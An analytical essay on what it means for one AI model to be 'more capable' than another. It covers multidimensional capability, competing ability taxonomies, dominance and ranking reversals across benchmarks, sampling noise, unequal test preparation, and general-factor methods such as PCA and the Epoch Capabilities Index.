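To count as "healthy", something must normally meet the standard on every dimension. To count as "sick", it need only meet the standard for sickness on one, and for "clever" the number depends on context. Part of Sassoon's evidence is that people say "healthy except for cholesterol" but not "a duck except for the beak". "Capable except at arithmetic" sounds ordinary, so "capable" seems to belong with "healthy". Fadlon, Sassoon and Schumacher also found experimental support for the general idea when they asked 42 Hebrew speakers to rate phrases that count dimensions. Ratings were high for adjectives whatever the subject matter, but for nouns they depended on the kind of thing the noun named.

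The comparative has two readings on this account. "John is healthier than Mary" can mean that he does better than she does on enough of the dimensions, which for "healthier" usually means all or most. It can also mean that he is healthy in more respects than she is. The two readings can give opposite results for AI models, as in this invented case, where the standard on every dimension is 60:

| Dimension | Model A | Model B |
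|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90 | 70 |
| Mathematics | 90 | 70 |
| Law | 90 | 70 |
| Medicine | 50 | 70 |
| Writing | 50 | 70 |

A does better on three of the five dimensions, so A is more capable if "enough" means most. If "enough" means all, neither is more capable. B meets the standard on all five dimensions and A on only three, so B is capable in more respects. Sassoon's theory explains how people can argue about "more capable" while agreeing on every score, but it doesn't determine which reading to use. Counting also ignores the size of each lead. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, take a more general approach, in which the meaning of such adjectives involves a function that aggregates the dimensions, and counting is one way to aggregate them.

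A looser view is that capability is a cluster of abilities that tend to go together, with no exact list and no single ability that a capable system must have. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, develops this view for general intelligence by comparing it with a biological species. Reproduction and shared ancestry keep the members of a species alike in many ways, although hybrids blur the boundary. Reynolds argues that an intelligent agent similarly has mechanisms that hold its set of abilities together under stress. For instance, someone whose working memory is failing may compensate with long-term knowledge.

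If that is right, a profile measured on one day is incomplete. In one of Reynolds's examples, a model scores 70% on reasoning problems one day and 30% on similar problems the next. Another model that scored 60% both times might reasonably count as the better reasoner. But the evidence that the abilities form a cluster comes mainly from people, and an AI model may have some of them without the others. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination nobody would expect in a person who had learned mathematics in the ordinary way.

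### Two lists of abilities

All these accounts depend on some view of what the dimensions are. Two research groups have drawn up detailed lists that are very different from each other.

Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure it, they derived ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

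*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method for explaining and predicting which questions a model will get right. ADeLe starts by rating how much each question demands on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. The researchers wrote the rating rules and had GPT-4o apply them to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On most of the knowledge scales, level 1 corresponds to elementary school and level 5 to graduate study or beyond, according to *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis of the ADeLe results.

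A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it would get half the questions right, counting only questions that demand no more on any other scale. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that a tester could push that score below 40% by repeating the hardest questions hundreds of times, but the ability would still be 4.3. ADeLe levels are therefore closer to capabilities than ordinary benchmark scores are.

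The table sorts the entries on both lists into rough groups.

| Area | Hendrycks and colleagues | ADeLe |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1 | 5, for different fields |
| Memory | 3: working memory, storage, retrieval | 0 |
| Language | 1: reading and writing | 2: comprehension, expression |
| Mathematics | 1 | 1: quantitative reasoning |
| Other reasoning | 1: solving unfamiliar problems | 4: logic, space, abstraction, other minds |
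| Attention and monitoring one's own thinking | 0 | 4 |
| Sight and hearing | 2 | 0 |
| Speed | 1 | 0 |
| How unusual or long the task is | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 18 |

A well-read model that can't remember anything new will look much better on the ADeLe list, which has five entries for knowledge and none for memory. Zhou and colleagues leave out working memory and processing speed because they think these human concepts reveal little about AI systems. They also leave out hearing because their questions are all text. Hendrycks and colleagues include memory and speed because they are comparing AI with people. Neither list is a mistake, but a claim that one model is "ahead on most abilities" could be true on one list and false on the other.

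Neither set of dimensions includes coding. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure general mental abilities and exclude specialised, economically valuable know-how. ADeLe places computer science under knowledge of the formal sciences, and a programming problem may also demand logic and attention. Coding is an obvious dimension to someone choosing a model to write software, but these researchers treat it as a kind of work that draws on several dimensions.

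Colour again shows how both can be right. A painter may describe a colour by its hue, saturation and brightness, while a computer screen produces the same colour by mixing red, green and blue light. Each method uses three numbers, but making a grey lighter changes only one of the painter's numbers and all three of the screen's, so the number of dimensions that change depends on the description used. A buyer's list of jobs and a psychologist's list of abilities may similarly describe the same model in different terms.

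A good list of dimensions should leave little out. An ideal one would determine how well a model does on any task, as hue, saturation and brightness determine a colour. The ADeLe Team tested how close their scales come by training a predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor used a question's demands to estimate whether the model would answer it correctly. The team then tried the predictors on questions from tasks not used in training. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the predictor rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. The scales therefore capture much, but not all, of what makes questions hard for models.

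The abilities on a list may also be hard to measure separately. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that advanced mathematics requires reasoning as well as mathematical skill. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes such a problem for ADeLe. Suppose a question demands level 4 in the formal sciences and level 3 in the natural sciences, and a model's true levels are 6 and 1. The model will probably fail because it knows too little natural science. But the question's highest demand is in the formal sciences, so the method counts the failure against the model's ability in the formal sciences.

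### Splitting and merging dimensions

Zhou and colleagues propose treating two dimensions as one if nobody could write a question that demands a lot of one and little of the other. It isn't enough that the two usually go together in existing benchmarks. For example, the ADeLe scale for abstraction has correlations above 0.8 with two other scales, but some questions may still demand a lot on one scale and nothing on another.

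The rule is useful for merging dimensions, but it doesn't determine when to stop splitting them. ADeLe has a single scale for the natural sciences, but a hard chemistry question may need no astronomy, so that scale could be split in two. Chemistry could then be divided further, and the same reasoning could turn ADeLe's five knowledge scales into fifty.

In practice, researchers choose the number of dimensions that suits their purpose. One standard account of human abilities lists 16 broad ones, including smell and touch. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities and defined their ten from the rest. The same paper then reduces those ten to two. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* combines the 18 ADeLe scales into ten groups, partly because there was too little data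 on human performance to use all 18.

If people compare models by counting the dimensions on which each one leads, the result can depend on how finely they divide those dimensions. Suppose model A scores 80 in coding and 60 in writing, while model B scores 70 in coding and 75 in writing. Each leads on one dimension. Now suppose someone divides coding into writing new programs, where A leads by 84 to 73, and fixing faulty ones, where A leads by 76 to 67. A then leads on two of the three dimensions. If they instead divide writing into essays, where B leads by 76 to 62, and letters, where B leads by 74 to 58, B leads on two of the three. In both cases, the new scores average to the original ones.

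| List of dimensions | A leads on | B leads on |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, writing | 1 | 1 |
| New programs, fixing programs, writing | 2 | 1 |
| Coding, essays, letters | 1 | 2 |

Which model leads on more dimensions depends entirely on which dimension was split, although neither model has changed. Both splits also pass the redundancy rule, since a programmer can write a new program without fixing an old one, and a person can write letters without writing essays.

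Something similar happens with real scores. Researchers who study human abilities treat storing and retrieving long-term memories as one broad ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues list them separately and give each 10%. Merging the two, averaging their scores and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally would raise GPT-5 from 57% to about 61%, because its zero for storage would count for less. GPT-4 would rise only from 27% to about 28%. Reynolds also separates storage from retrieval, but his illustrative weights give each 7%, so together they count for as much as reasoning, at 14%. Splitting the weight along with the ability keeps memory from getting a larger share just because it is listed as two abilities.

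Fixing the list in advance is another partial remedy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the ten-ability definition prevents a system from passing on a favourable subset, because nobody can narrow the list after seeing the results without openly revising the definition. But a list chosen in advance can still favour one model by accident.

The ADeLe Team found that the initial choice of dimensions matters little, provided that researchers use real results to build predictive models and keep the dimensions that turn out to be relevant. Researchers therefore needn't worry much about the list when they want to predict whether a model will succeed at a task. But this reasoning doesn't apply to counting the dimensions on which each model leads, because two lists could predict equally well and still divide the same abilities into different numbers of entries.

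Some comparisons depend less than others on how abilities are divided. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so GPT-4 can't have a higher average score on any group of them. Splitting the abilities further might still reveal a narrower skill at which GPT-4 was better.

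## Checking whether the ranking reverses between benchmarks

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every relevant dimension and better on at least one. GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on the ten abilities. Dominance makes "more capable" easy to defend, because nobody has to decide how much each dimension matters.

To see why, let a₁ to a_k be model A's levels on k dimensions, b₁ to b_k be model B's, and w₁ to w_k be positive weights that add up to one. A's weighted average exceeds B's by

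w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + w_k(a_k − b_k)

If A dominates B, meaning it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, then A has the higher weighted average whatever positive weights are used. A also comes out ahead under any other rule that ranks a model higher for being better on one dimension and no worse on the rest. A critic who still denies that A is more capable has to dispute the measurements or name a relevant dimension that the comparison leaves out.

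The test also avoids a problem with averages, which can change when a benchmark is counted twice. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) added copies of existing benchmarks to a table of scores for 354 model configurations. With all benchmarks weighted equally, the copies moved models by about two places on average. Splitting a dimension can change whether A dominates B, but copying a benchmark can't, because A leads on the copy exactly when it leads on the original.

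### How often one model dominates another

Suppose that a lead on one dimension tells us nothing about the others, and that each model is equally likely to lead on each. A then leads on all k dimensions with probability (1/2)^k, and so does B. One of them dominates with probability

2 × (1/2)^k = 2^(1−k)

This is 50% for two dimensions, but only about 0.2% for ten.

A model that is better at one thing is often better at others too. We can represent this by splitting A's lead on each dimension into a general part G, which is the same on every dimension, and a specific part S, which varies. Suppose G and the k specific parts are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero, with negative values meaning that B is ahead. A leads on a dimension when G + S is above zero, which means S is greater than −G. So A leads on every dimension if −G is smaller than all k specific parts. Each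 of these k + 1 numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1/(k + 1). B has the same chance, so the probability that one of the two leads on every dimension is 2/(k + 1).

| Number of dimensions | Chance of dominance, unrelated leads | Chance of dominance, leads with a shared part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 18 | 0.0008% | 11% |

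The leads in the last column have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Dominance would be even more common if the correlation were stronger or if the two models differed greatly in general ability.

Dominance does occur in real results. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, had nine models play 14 dialogue games, such as describing a word without using certain other words, in the 24 official languages of the European Union and six others. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.8 in all 30 languages. If a coin flip decided the winner in each language, the chance of one model winning all 30 would be about one in 500 million. In 26 of the 36 pairs of models, one model beat the other in every language. The games were the same in each language, so it isn't surprising that a model ahead in one tends to be ahead in the others. Some of these cases are fragile. GLM-5.2 dominates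 Gemma-4, but its lead in Portuguese is only 0.2 points, and Hakimov and colleagues ran each language once and warn readers not to rely on small differences.

### Reversals between subjects, weightings and languages

Other studies have found many reversals. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks in which a classifier has labelled each question by subject and skill. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 English questions. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) changed order between the ranking on science questions and the ranking on questions about art and sports. About half would be expected to change order if the two rankings were unrelated. A model's best and worst ranks across the subjects typically differed by five places.

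Models with nearly equal overall accuracy could still score differently on individual subjects. Among pairs whose overall accuracy differed by at most five percentage points, the median overall gap was 1.2 points, but the median of their average gaps across subjects was 4.7 points. The choice of questions could also change which model a buyer picks. Qwen3-Next-80B came first on a general mix of English questions, but Qwen3-30B, a smaller model from the same family, came first on questions chosen to suit a legal chatbot.

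*ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranked 304 models on Chinese-language tests three times, using the same scores but different weights. One ranking gave language 40% of the weight, another gave education, medicine, finance and law 60% between them, and the third gave half to reasoning and mathematics. The largest change in a model's rank between these weightings averaged 11.4 places across models, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from first to twelfth. If one model outscores another on every dimension, no choice of weights can reverse their order, so in every pair that changed places, each model must outscore the other on at least one dimension.

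A shift of 11.4 places is less than 4% of a table with 304 entries, so the typical model stayed in roughly the same part of the ranking. On two older Chinese benchmarks, models moved only about five places in the same exercise, which suggests the amount of reversal depends on how different the test's parts are. The exact figures need some caution because the question counts for the paper's six subject areas add up to 175,971, not the stated total of 207,843.

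Rankings can depend on language as well as subject. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) ranked six language models by how generously they marked AI-written software for 55 tasks, with instructions in eight languages. Of the 15 pairs of models, 7 reversed significantly between languages, and the other eight kept the same order in all eight languages. GPT-4o's marks averaged 36 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English but 11 points lower in Spanish. Giving higher marks doesn't make a model a better judge, so the study doesn't show that a ranking by capability depends on language.

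Votes on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, are better evidence of which answers people find useful. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 comparisons of 52 models. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but last for Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

Researchers often summarise this kind of disagreement with Kendall's τ (tau), which *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for learning from tables that contain text, defines as

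τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs in opposite order ÷ all pairs)

Two rankings have a τ of 1 if they are identical and 0 if they disagree about half the pairs. Hakimov and colleagues used τ to compare the English results of their dialogue games with four other rankings. It was 0.60 with Arena's votes, 0.40 with a test of graduate-level science, 0.20 with Humanity's Last Exam and 0.00 with BrowseComp, which tests how well models find things on the web.

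The four values seem to decline steadily as the tests become less conversational, but they come from only five models, or ten pairs, and correspond to two, three, four and five reversed pairs. A random ordering of five models would agree with a given ranking at 0.60 or better about 12% of the time. Hakimov and colleagues call the figures descriptive and add that they took the other scores from the companies that make the models, which used different procedures.

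### Sampling noise

A reversal can have several causes, and the simplest is chance. Every benchmark is a limited selection of questions, and a different selection would have given somewhat different scores. Suppose that A gets 62 of 100 questions right on a coding test and B gets 58, while on a law test A gets 55 and B gets 59. If we treat the two models' results as independent, the standard error of the difference on the coding test is

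√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.58 × 0.42/100) ≈ 0.069

or 6.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the data fit anything from a ten-point lead for B to an eighteen-point lead for A. The law result is just as uncertain. With 2,500 questions in each test and the same percentages, the margin would shrink to 2.7 points either way, and the reversal would be convincing. Testers can often manage with fewer questions by comparing the models question by question, since both face the same hard ones.

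A reversal needs two real leads, so both intervals have to exclude zero. Mahmood and colleagues applied this rule to the two languages with the most strongly opposed results for each pair of models, counting a reversal only if the first model was significantly ahead in one language and the second in the other. They corrected for testing 15 pairs but not for picking the two languages after seeing the results, so their weaker findings are less secure than the published significance levels suggest.

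Many published score gaps are too small to show that a ranking really reversed. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports that its 899-question test can't separate models less than about two points apart. BenchHub gives no confidence interval for its 29.5%, so some of those 31 pairs may be near-ties that changed order by chance. Moondra and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 50 votes when they compared how widely scores spread within each group, but even a group several times that size has few votes for each of 52 models. Grok-4's last place is therefore not enough evidence on its own.

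What counts as noise also depends on the claim. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) compares speech-recognition models in 50 languages. It resampled its test recordings 5,000 times and checked how often each pair of models kept its order. Of 210 pairs, 201 kept their order in at least 97.5% of the draws when only the speakers were resampled, and 183 did when the languages were resampled as well. The first figure is relevant to a claim about those 50 languages, while generalising to other languages calls for the second.

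For whole rankings, a tester can check how much the results vary within a single benchmark. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes taking random subsets of the original test, each as large as the rival set of questions, and measuring how well the subsets' rankings agree. If the rival set's ranking agrees with the original much less than the subsets' rankings do, the small number of questions can't fully explain the difference. *STRABLE* estimates that even two benchmarks with 54 datasets each, drawn from the same source, would rank about 7% of pairs in opposite order.

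Fang and colleagues ran a similar check. Their system normally skips some questions to save money, so they tested 50 of the models on the full set. The average shift in rank was 10.8 places, close to the original 11.4. Skipped questions were therefore not the main cause of the instability. However, the full set is itself only a selection of questions, and this check doesn't measure the noise from that selection.

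### Unequal preparation

Some benchmarks rank models differently even when they are supposed to test the same thing. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examines two cybersecurity benchmarks that both include rating the severity of software vulnerabilities and identifying attackers. The τ between their rankings of the same ten models was only 0.29 for rating severity and 0.24 for identifying attackers. The benchmarks had different rules for finding the answer in a model's output, accepting alternative names and awarding marks. A model may do badly under such rules because it writes its answers in an unexpected form.

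Models differ in how much their training has prepared them for a test's format. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this preparation "training on the test task". It isn't cheating, because the developer doesn't train the model on the actual test questions. But if one company includes many multiple-choice science questions in its training data and another doesn't, the first company's model may lead on a multiple-choice science test without being better at science in general.

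Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested how model rankings change when every model gets the same preparation for a benchmark. They used 61 open-weight models from six families and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model (trained it a little further) on the training examples. They tried three settings per model, kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions, and tested it on the benchmark. This produced 1,464 tuned models. They ranked the models on each benchmark before and after tuning, and compared the rankings for all 276 pairs of benchmarks.

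| Rankings compared | τ before tuning | Pairs reversed | τ after tuning | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 benchmarks, on average | 0.52 | 24% | 0.76 | 12% |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 22.5% | 0.84 | 8% |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) and the others | 0.23 | 38.5% | 0.74 | 13% |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Equal preparation removed almost two thirds of the reversals between mathematics tests. This result is especially informative because a model being better at mathematics than at law can't explain why two mathematics tests disagree.

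Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that the agreement reflects real differences between models, rather than tuning simply making them all alike. Before any tuning, they measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from Wikipedia and two other sites. Among models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, this ranking agreed with the benchmark rankings after tuning at 0.78. If tuning had created the new order, the earlier measurement should not have predicted it so well. For models that had already had such training, the agreement was only 0.51.

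The study was also limited to models that are small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and mostly to multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers dropped six other benchmarks on which tuning had gone wrong, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve, and this may have made the remaining results look more consistent. They also note that some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models, so the method is difficult to apply to many of the models people most want to compare.

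### Whether potential is the same as capability

Zhang and colleagues say that their method measures a model's "potential", and they recommend it alongside ordinary testing. Potential doesn't count as capability under Harding and Sharadin's definition, because testers may vary the set-up but not the model, and fine-tuning produces a different model. Zhang and colleagues used up to 50,000 training examples for a benchmark, which is enough to teach a model new material as well as the format of the answers, so a model that can answer medical questions after fine-tuning may not have been able to answer them before.

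Unequal preparation doesn't always make a comparison between models unfair. Training a model on a lot of mathematics may make it better at mathematics. Its higher score on a mathematics test is misleading only if the model has learned features of that particular test, such as its style of question, and does no better on other mathematical problems.

A lighter form of preparation helps to separate the two. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave each model one example with its answer. They then trained it on the benchmark's questions, rewarding it for giving the most common answer among its own attempts. This training used no answer key, so a model couldn't pick up facts it didn't have. Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model built for mathematics, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better.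 The published scores of those versions averaged 27 points higher than the original's, but the gap almost vanished once all the models, including the original, had been trained this way. Versions that had earlier been trained on answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept a lead.

This suggests that the original model could already solve many of the problems it had been failing. But that conclusion depends on what counts as reliable success. Rewarding the most common answer can turn a solution that the model finds in six attempts out of ten into one that it finds nearly every time. If capability requires success on a single attempt, the practice made the model more capable. But Harding and Sharadin let testers choose how to sample a model's output, which includes taking the most common of many answers. On this reading, the model already had the capability before the practice began.

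So if a reversal disappears after light practice without an answer key, it probably didn't reflect a difference in capability, but if removing it takes thousands of worked examples, the models may well have differed in what they could do when they were released. The result can also depend on the choice of examples. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on four different sets of reasoning problems, and its accuracy on the same mathematics test varied by more than 16 points.

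The relevant comparison depends on how someone plans to use the model. Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, explains that ordinary leaderboards show which model works best immediately, while rankings after tuning show which one adapts best. A hospital that will train a model on its own records has good reason to care about the ranking after tuning. But most customers will use a model as it comes, so when a company announces that its new model is "more capable", the claim should be about how well it works without further tuning.

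### What a reversal rules out

The remaining explanation is that the models really have different profiles. This is convincing when both leads are too large to be chance, the tests use comparable marking rules, and the reversal doesn't depend on familiarity with one test. Agreement among several tests of each dimension strengthens the case. In Fang and colleagues' data, models built to act as agents averaged 74.8 on using software tools, against 62.4 for general commercial models, but 68.7 on education, against 72.3. Fang and colleagues attribute the lead in tool use mainly to format, because the agent models had trained on the exact way of calling tools that the benchmark required. A second test with another format would show how much of the lead reflects better tool use.

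If the ranking of two models really reverses between two relevant dimensions, neither model dominates the other, but one may still be more capable overall. A decathlete can lose several events and still win the decathlon, because the sport has a rule for adding up the results. Reversals show that an overall ranking of AI models needs such a rule too, but a good one may exist. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* therefore concludes too quickly from its results that capability "is not a single scalar" (a single number).

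Some reversals hardly matter to the overall result. In Hakimov and colleagues' scores, DeepSeek-V4-Pro beats Gemma-4 in 26 languages, by almost ten points on average and by 30 in Maltese. Gemma leads in French, Portuguese, Serbian and Ukrainian, by 2.4 points at most. If languages within each group are weighted equally, Gemma comes out ahead overall only when its four languages receive about 88% of the total weight. Someone who needs a model for Portuguese might still choose Gemma, but few people would call it more capable across the 30 languages.

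Nemotron-3-Ultra and Gemma-4 are harder to rank. Nemotron leads in 18 languages, including English, Chinese and Turkish, and Gemma leads in the other 12, including Arabic, Polish and Ukrainian. Nemotron's average is less than three points higher, and an average weighted towards central and eastern European languages could put Gemma first.

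## Testing whether one number can stand for capability

A rule for combining dimensions would matter little if they all measured nearly the same thing. Five imprecise thermometers in one room may disagree about which of two afternoons was warmer, but nobody has to decide which thermometer matters most. If benchmarks are like those thermometers, most reversals in model rankings are measurement error, and "more capable" refers to a single dimension even when speakers don't name it. For more than a century, psychologists have argued about whether mental tests measure one underlying ability, and AI researchers have adopted their methods.

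### Spearman's general factor and Thomson's dice

The psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, compared schoolchildren's ability to tell apart sounds, weights and shades of light with how clever other people judged them to be. He had three sensory tests and three rankings of intelligence for the 24 children of a village school. All nine correlations between a test and a ranking were positive, and they averaged 0.38, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

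Spearman believed that errors of measurement had pulled this figure down. The intelligence rankings correlated with one another at only 0.55 on average, and the sensory tests at only 0.25. To estimate how closely the thing behind the rankings matched the thing behind the tests, he corrected for both:

0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 1

Spearman concluded that the sensory tests had the same common element as the rankings, and called it "General Intelligence". Psychologists now call it the general factor, or g. He accepted that people have specific abilities too, but thought these showed up only when he compared very similar activities, such as two kinds of Latin exercise.

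Spearman later looked for the general factor in a whole table of correlations. If the tests share only this factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of each test's own correlation with the factor. Tests that correlate with it at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 will correlate with one another at 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Any two columns of the table are then proportional, and Spearman treated this pattern as proof of a general factor.

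Another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced nearly the same pattern with dice. He imagined boys taking ten tests, with each score the total of several dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards one test only, and none counted towards more than five. The correlation between two tests depends on the dice they share:

r = shared dice / √(dice in one test × dice in the other)

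Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice to generate test scores for 36 imaginary boys. One test used 20 dice and another used 21, and because they had five dice in common, their scores correlated at 0.24. The results passed Spearman's check for a general factor even though there wasn't one. Thomson calculated that even a thousand boys would not be enough to distinguish his arrangement from one with a real general factor.

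This could also happen with AI models. Suppose a coding test draws equally on reading and logic, a mathematics test on logic and arithmetic, and a bookkeeping test on arithmetic and reading. Suppose the three abilities are unrelated. Each pair of tests shares one ability out of two, so by Thomson's formula the correlation between any two tests is 0.5. A model that does well on one test will tend to do well on the others, although no ability contributes to all three.

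Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, because he had shown only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish it from many overlapping abilities. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) repeated his exercise on a computer with 1,000 simulated people, 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities. A single factor accounted for 48% of the variation in scores and passed a standard check of whether one factor was enough. The average share over a thousand repetitions was lower, at 29%.

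Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman against Thomson's later theory, in which the mind contains a large pool of small "bonds" and each test draws on a random selection of them. Tredoux argues that if any bond can help with any test, each bond is already a piece of general ability, and Thomson has only divided Spearman's factor into parts. This is a good objection to the later theory, but it does not apply to the dice or the bookkeeping example, where no ability helps with every test. Even if Tredoux is right about the pool, two models could have the same number of bonds but different ones.

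### Principal component analysis

AI researchers often look for a general factor with principal component analysis. With two benchmarks, such as coding and mathematics, each model can be plotted as a dot on a chart with one score on each axis. If the dots form a long, thin cloud, a line along its length preserves most of the differences between the models. A model's position on that line is its first component, a weighted sum of its two scores. Its position across the width of the cloud is its second component. With forty benchmarks the chart has forty axes, but the method is the same. It finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation, then the one that captures the most of what is left.

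If K tests all correlate with one another at r, and the researcher first puts their scores on a common scale, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

The first component explains (1 + 2 × 0.5)/3, or 67%, of the variance in the coding, mathematics and bookkeeping tests. Three unrelated abilities can therefore produce a large first component. With ten tests and the same correlations, the figure would be 55%, so percentages from sets of different sizes aren't strictly comparable.

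Whenever all the correlations between tests are positive, the first component gives every test a positive weight. *g, a Statistical Myth* explains that this follows from the algebra, so it tells us nothing beyond the fact that the correlations are positive. The essay also applies a similar method to ten measurements of cars. The first factor is roughly size, the second separates sports cars from minivans, and together they describe 83% of the variation. They are a useful summary, but a bigger car isn't necessarily a better one. Likewise, a first component ranks models by capability only if its tests are a fair selection of what "capable" covers.

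### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and it can compare models that never took the same test. It relies on a formula for the score that model m should get on benchmark b:

predicted score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope α_b controls how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, where the slope is 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI,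 where it is 0.21.

Models that took several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that took different ones. Suppose the slope is 0.1 on both an easy test and a hard one, and model C scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, C's capability is ten points above the easy test's difficulty and ten below the hard test's, so the hard test is 20 points harder. Suppose also that A took only the easy test and scored 88%, which puts it 20 points above that test's difficulty, while B took only the hard test and scored 50%, which puts it level with that test's difficulty. A and B are then equally capable. In practice, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores, and gives each capability a range of plausible values. Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% to include a model.

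The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore arbitrarily assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so an ECI of 160 is meaningful only relative to those two values.

Because all the slopes in the formula are positive, the model with the higher capability has the higher predicted score on every benchmark, and any reversal has to count as noise. GPT-6 Astra has a slightly higher ECI than Claude Fable 5.1, so it should be ahead on everything, yet Fable leads on Epoch's own software engineering index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch produces such an index by keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and estimating each model's capability again from the benchmarks in one field. A model with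 a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, and worse at other things. If one number were enough, these separate estimates would differ only by chance.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, says that it assumes one number is enough for simplicity, and that this assumption is "of course" false. One of its sections is headed "AI capabilities cannot be fully described by a single number". The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Some of its errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models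 did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the ECI to an IQ test and accepts that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

### How much one component captures

Most studies of AI benchmarks have found a strong first component or factor. An early study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), used 591 models and 12 tests from a public leaderboard. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only "achievement", meaning what a model has picked up in training. They also stress that a general factor can appear at any level of ability. The factor describes how the members of a group differ, so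 a group of weak models may have a larger general factor than a group of strong ones.

More recent figures vary with the models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor that accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Burnham (2025), in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found a factor that accounts for only about half of the variation in the data behind the ECI. He used only benchmarks created since 2023 and filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

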